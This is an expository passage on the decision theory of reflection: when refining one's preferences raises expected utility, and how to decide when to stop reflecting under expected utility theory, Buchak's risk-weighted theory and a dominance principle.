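Suppose a woman's best option is a holiday abroad, with a utility of 10, and she hasn't considered whether to go to a city or the coast. She thinks she is equally likely to find both worth 10 or to find one worth 14 and the other 6. With q at 1/2, the average is 10 in both cases. But after reflecting she can choose the better one, so she expects 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 14 = 12, which makes reflection worth 2 units to her.

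The proof generalises this example. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. So if she refines her best option, her best choice afterwards must have a higher expected utility than her best choice before.

London and Mohseni also show that refinement can make some measurements unnecessary. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than any alternative, and then wouldn't need to know how much honesty is worth compared with compassion. They prove only that this has some chance of happening, provided the person thinks such an option is possible.

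The main theorem treats the utilities a person has after reflection as the right ones to judge by. Suppose the city and the coast are really worth 10 each, and the figures 14 and 6 come from a passing mood. The example still satisfies both assumptions, and the woman still expects to gain 2 units, but she will gain nothing. The theorem also covers only cases where she specifies more precisely what she already cares about. If thinking about holidays made her stop caring about travel, she would need some other way to decide whether that was an improvement.

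### When to stop reflecting

London and Mohseni's main theorem assumes that reflection has no cost. They also prove that if each round of reflection has a fixed cost and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, a person should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If the expected gains are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and each round costs 0.4, she should reflect three times, for a net expected gain of 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3.

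This rule already uses a decision theory. Suppose the woman has booked a trip that she knows is worth 10. Considering alternatives would take time and effort that she values at 1.5, and would give her an even chance of finding a trip worth 14. Under expected utility theory, the value of considering them is 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × 10 − 1.5 = 10.5, so she should do it. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the value is 10 + 1/4 × 4 − 1.5 = 9.5, so she should keep her booking without considering alternatives.

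The rule also uses provisional values. If the best alternative would be worth only 12, then under expected utility theory reflecting would score 9.5 and she should stop. But she may have to reflect to tell 12 from 14, and whether to reflect is the decision she faces. She could consider how carefully to estimate the gain, but that is another decision with its own benefits and drawbacks. This regress, like the one Bermúdez found when words and deeds conflict, has no obvious end.

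A weaker principle, dominance, can limit the deliberation. Suppose she is confident that all this deliberation could never gain her more than 4 units, and that each further level loses her at least 0.5. A plan to go through nine levels would lose her at least 4.5, so it would leave her worse off than choosing immediately, whatever she discovered. The plan is therefore ruled out by dominance, a principle that holds in both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory. She still needs values for the loss per level and the largest possible gain, but they can be very rough. She can't use this argument to find the best of the shorter plans.

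In practice, people also stop without calculating when to stop. Someone might sleep on every large decision once and then choose. The habit could be good even if they can't prove it, and a bad result might be a reason to change it. Regnault stopped similarly when he chose the air thermometer for all temperatures above 100°C without having shown that air expands evenly.
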